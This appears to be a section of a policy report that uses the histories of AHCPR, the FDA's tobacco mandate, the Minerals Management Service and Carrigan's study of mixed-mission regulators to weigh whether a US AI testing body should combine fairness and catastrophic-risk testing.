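The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) is the comparison case in this group because its mission was narrow and never widened. Congress created it in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. It had no authority over doctors or insurers. It began publishing treatment guidelines in 1992 and eventually issued 19, each written by a separate panel of outside experts.

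In December 1994, AHCPR's *New Practice Guidelines for Acute Low Back Problems* recommended nonprescription painkillers and mild exercise, such as walking, for most people with acute back pain. The panel had found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*.

Surgeons feared losing income. If government experts thought an operation was no better than exercise, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, might stop paying for it, and private insurers might follow. *Newtered* describes the campaign that followed. Surgeons sent Congress letters accusing the panel of bias, and one of them founded the non-profit Center for Patient Advocacy to lobby against the whole agency. A maker of screws for spinal operations asked a court to stop publication. The North American Spine Society, the main professional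 body for back surgeons, accused the agency of wasting public money.

The new Republican majority in the House was looking for agencies to close and was receptive to the campaign. AHCPR came close to abolition in 1995, and Congress cut its budget by about a fifth. Richard Deyo, a back-pain researcher involved in the guideline, told Dynamic Chiropractic that the surgeons' letters had ended the agency's guideline work (*AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*). From 1996 the agency reviewed evidence and left other organisations to write recommendations. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy", and it continued its core mission of research.

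The breadth of AHCPR's mandate can't explain any of this. One of its findings threatened a well-organised profession, and the agency had few organised supporters because patients with back pain don't lobby as a group. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, quoting a 2003 history in Health Affairs, notes that other medical groups had criticised the agency before. Timing also mattered, because some Republicans associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health plan, much as the US institute later suffered from its association with Biden.

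### The FDA and tobacco

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of food, medicines and medical devices. In 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress granted it in 2009, in a bill the Senate passed 79 to 17.

The objections to having the FDA regulate tobacco resembled those to a joint AI mandate. The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned Congress in 2007 that regulating a product that can't be made safe might undermine the agency's public health role. Richard Burr, a Republican senator from the tobacco state of North Carolina, proposed a new agency to regulate tobacco instead, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

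The commissioner's fear did not come true in any obvious way. Regular funding from Congress for the FDA's other work rose by roughly half over the next ten years, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the public lost trust in the agency during the pandemic, but over vaccines and treatments, which were core work. In April 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs and removed the head of the tobacco centre, in a round of cuts that also hit the offices for food and drugs.

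The design of the 2009 law and the politics around it may have helped. Tobacco has its own centre with its own director, funded by fees from tobacco companies. The law forbids the FDA to spend those fees on anything else or, with minor exceptions, to spend its other money on tobacco, which prevents the mission substitution that Tirole warned about. The largest cigarette company, Philip Morris, supported the bill, so the industry was divided. And by 2009 almost nobody in Congress disputed that smoking kills, whereas members still disagree about whether unequal selection rates count as discrimination.

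### Carrigan's 144 agencies

Four cases can't show how often breadth harms an agency. The best systematic evidence comes from Carrigan (2012), *Structured to Fail?*, a study of US regulators that also do other kinds of work. Between 2002 and 2008, President Bush's budget office rated nearly every federal programme using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. One part of the rating scored how far a programme had met its goals, from 0 to 100. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, weighted by spending.

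| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that mixed regulation with other work scored nine points lower than the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, and also when he compared only agencies within the same department. The difference is moderate. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mixed regulator would outscore a randomly chosen agency from the rest about 37 percent of the time.

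Carrigan found that both halves of mixed agencies did badly. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, with no sign that one half did well at the expense of the other, as Biber's theory of neglected secondary goals would predict. Confusion may be part of the explanation. In government surveys, 29 percent of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. But this accounted for only some of the performance gap, and Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, noted that researchers still know less about the mechanisms than about the general pattern.

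The scores are open to doubt. A shift in an agency's reputation from fairly liberal to fairly conservative was associated with a gain of about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing, which suggests that a Republican budget office rated conservative agencies more generously. Carrigan's adjustment for politics should remove most of this bias. A Cato Institute review of his later book raised another limit, that a regulator could score well by efficiently doing harm.

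Carrigan's most relevant results for AI testing come from repeating the analysis for agencies that combined other kinds of work, such as grants, loans or research, with something else. Of the six combinations, only providing services directly to the public alongside other work showed a statistically significant penalty. The estimate for research was a gain of 0.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly nine points either way, so the data can't rule out a penalty almost as large as the one for regulators.

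Carrigan's study does not test whether fairness and catastrophic-risk testing belong together, because the ratings classified programmes by type of activity, not by subject. Two research programmes on unrelated subjects in one agency would not have counted as a mixture. The study also measures how well agencies did their work, not whether they kept their political support. An agency can keep that support through years of poor work, and AHCPR nearly lost its support despite doing good work.

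### What broke up the offshore drilling regulator

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982. From the beginning, it oversaw the safety of offshore drilling, promoted offshore development by leasing areas of seabed, and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig sent several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Critics blamed the agency's mixed design for its lenient regulation, and within about a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, had begun to split it up. By October 2011 three agencies had replaced it and taken over all three of its jobs.

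Carrigan doubts the popular account. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly in Louisiana, so revenue collection had little chance to distract the safety inspectors. Promoting development was closer to the inspectors' work, but there he points to outside pressure. Politicians and much of the public wanted more drilling, and a separate safety regulator would have faced the same demand.

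Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, handled some consumer protection as well as interest rates and bank supervision. In response to the crisis, Congress moved the consumer protection work of the Fed and several other agencies into a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The bureau's only purpose is to protect customers, including from discrimination in lending. Republicans began attacking it almost at once, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered it to stop nearly all its work.

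Moving consumer protection from the Fed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the closest American precedent for giving fairness a separate agency, and it is discouraging for fairness campaigners. The separation kept the dispute over consumer protection away from the Fed, but it left the bureau to face its opponents alone. It also did not spare the Fed from political attack. Trump spent much of 2025 attacking its decisions on interest rates, the most central part of its mission.

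### The trouble with picking failures

People usually remember these agencies because something went wrong, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether mixing missions causes disasters. Of the 49 regulators in Carrigan's data, 38 also did other work. If disasters struck three of the 49 at random, all three would have several missions about 46 percent of the time, because most regulators do.

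Including the FDA doesn't solve this problem, because it was chosen for the opposite reason, its success. A fair test would start with every agency that Congress or a president gave a disputed new task in, say, the past 50 years, and compare their later budgets, powers and staff with those of similar agencies that received no such task. Nobody appears to have done this. Without such a test, the cases can show how an attack works and disprove sweeping claims, such as that a narrow mandate keeps an agency safe, but they can't show how likely a disputed new task is to harm an agency.

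They do allow a rough comparison of two explanations, the number of missions and the subject of the dispute.

| Agency | Was the disputed work a new mission? | Who felt threatened | What happened to the core work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Partly; the dispute began with core election work | Trump and conservative users of social media | Survived with a third fewer staff |
| FTC | No, a bolder use of existing powers | Several industries at once | Survived with narrower powers |
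| AHCPR | No | Back surgeons and a device maker | Survived with a smaller budget |
| FDA | Yes | Part of the tobacco industry | Carried on much as before |
| MMS | No, it had three missions from the start | Nobody; a disaster discredited it | Divided among three agencies |

The only clear case of a new mission was also the least harmful. People attacked CISA, the FTC and AHCPR because they thought a particular decision or finding threatened them, and two of the three agencies had not taken on a new mission. CISA also protects chemical plants, dams and telephone networks, and this range of work caused it no trouble with conservatives. These cases suggest that the subject of a dispute matters more than the number of missions, but five hand-picked cases are weak evidence. Breadth can still make things worse by giving opponents allies, as at the FTC, or by exposing more of an agency's staff to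 punishment, as at CISA.

### Which pattern fits an AI tester

The FTC's experience is the least relevant to a body that tests AI without regulating it. Industries joined forces against the commission because its decisions would have bound them, and a testing body writes no rules. A fairness programme could still recreate some of those conditions if its results ended up in lawsuits against the many employers and lenders that use the models it tested.

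AHCPR is a closer match. It only published evidence, but that evidence could affect payments because Medicare might act on it. AI tests have similar effects. The federal government can already suspend a model it has bought, and it restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026. A developer that could lose contracts has the same reason to attack the tester as back surgeons had to attack AHCPR, and leading developers have much more money. This applies to a biosecurity warning as much as to a discrimination audit, so leaving fairness out of the mandate would remove one source of opposition but leave the richest opponents.

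An AI tester could partly defend itself by following the agency's later design, publishing measurements and leaving the verdict to others. In the hiring example, it would report each group's selection rate, and the EEOC or a court would decide whether the gap is unlawful. Critics might then argue less about the tester's idea of fairness. However, campaigners might find such a tester less useful, and newspapers could still calculate and publish the ratio between the rates.

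CISA's experience is most relevant where testing touches political speech. Unlike an audit of a hiring tool, a test of whether a chatbot favours one party bears on what may be written, and officials' opinions about such tests will change with the government. If the US institute reported under Trump that a popular American chatbot leaned left, and a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, the new administration might view the institute as Trump viewed CISA, and the institute's biosecurity staff could suffer as a result. By this reasoning, political-neutrality testing is a riskier addition to a catastrophic-risk body than fairness testing. But opponents don't always make this distinction, and Cruz has cited CISA as a warning against new AI agencies in general, according to MeriTalk.

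An AI testing body could adopt only some of the FDA's protections. Separate centres and budget lines are easy enough to write into a law, but fees would be harder to arrange. A tester that relies on voluntary access can't easily charge the companies it depends on, and one funded by those companies would look captured by them.

In Carrigan's data, a body that only tests would not count as a mixed regulator, even if it tested for two dangers. It would become one if Congress later let it license models or fine developers while it still did research and advised companies. On this evidence, adding enforcement powers to a testing body is more likely to lower its performance than adding a second kind of test, the change most people argue about. Lawmakers who want binding rules could give enforcement to another agency and have the testers send it results, although close coordination between the two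 would then be harder.
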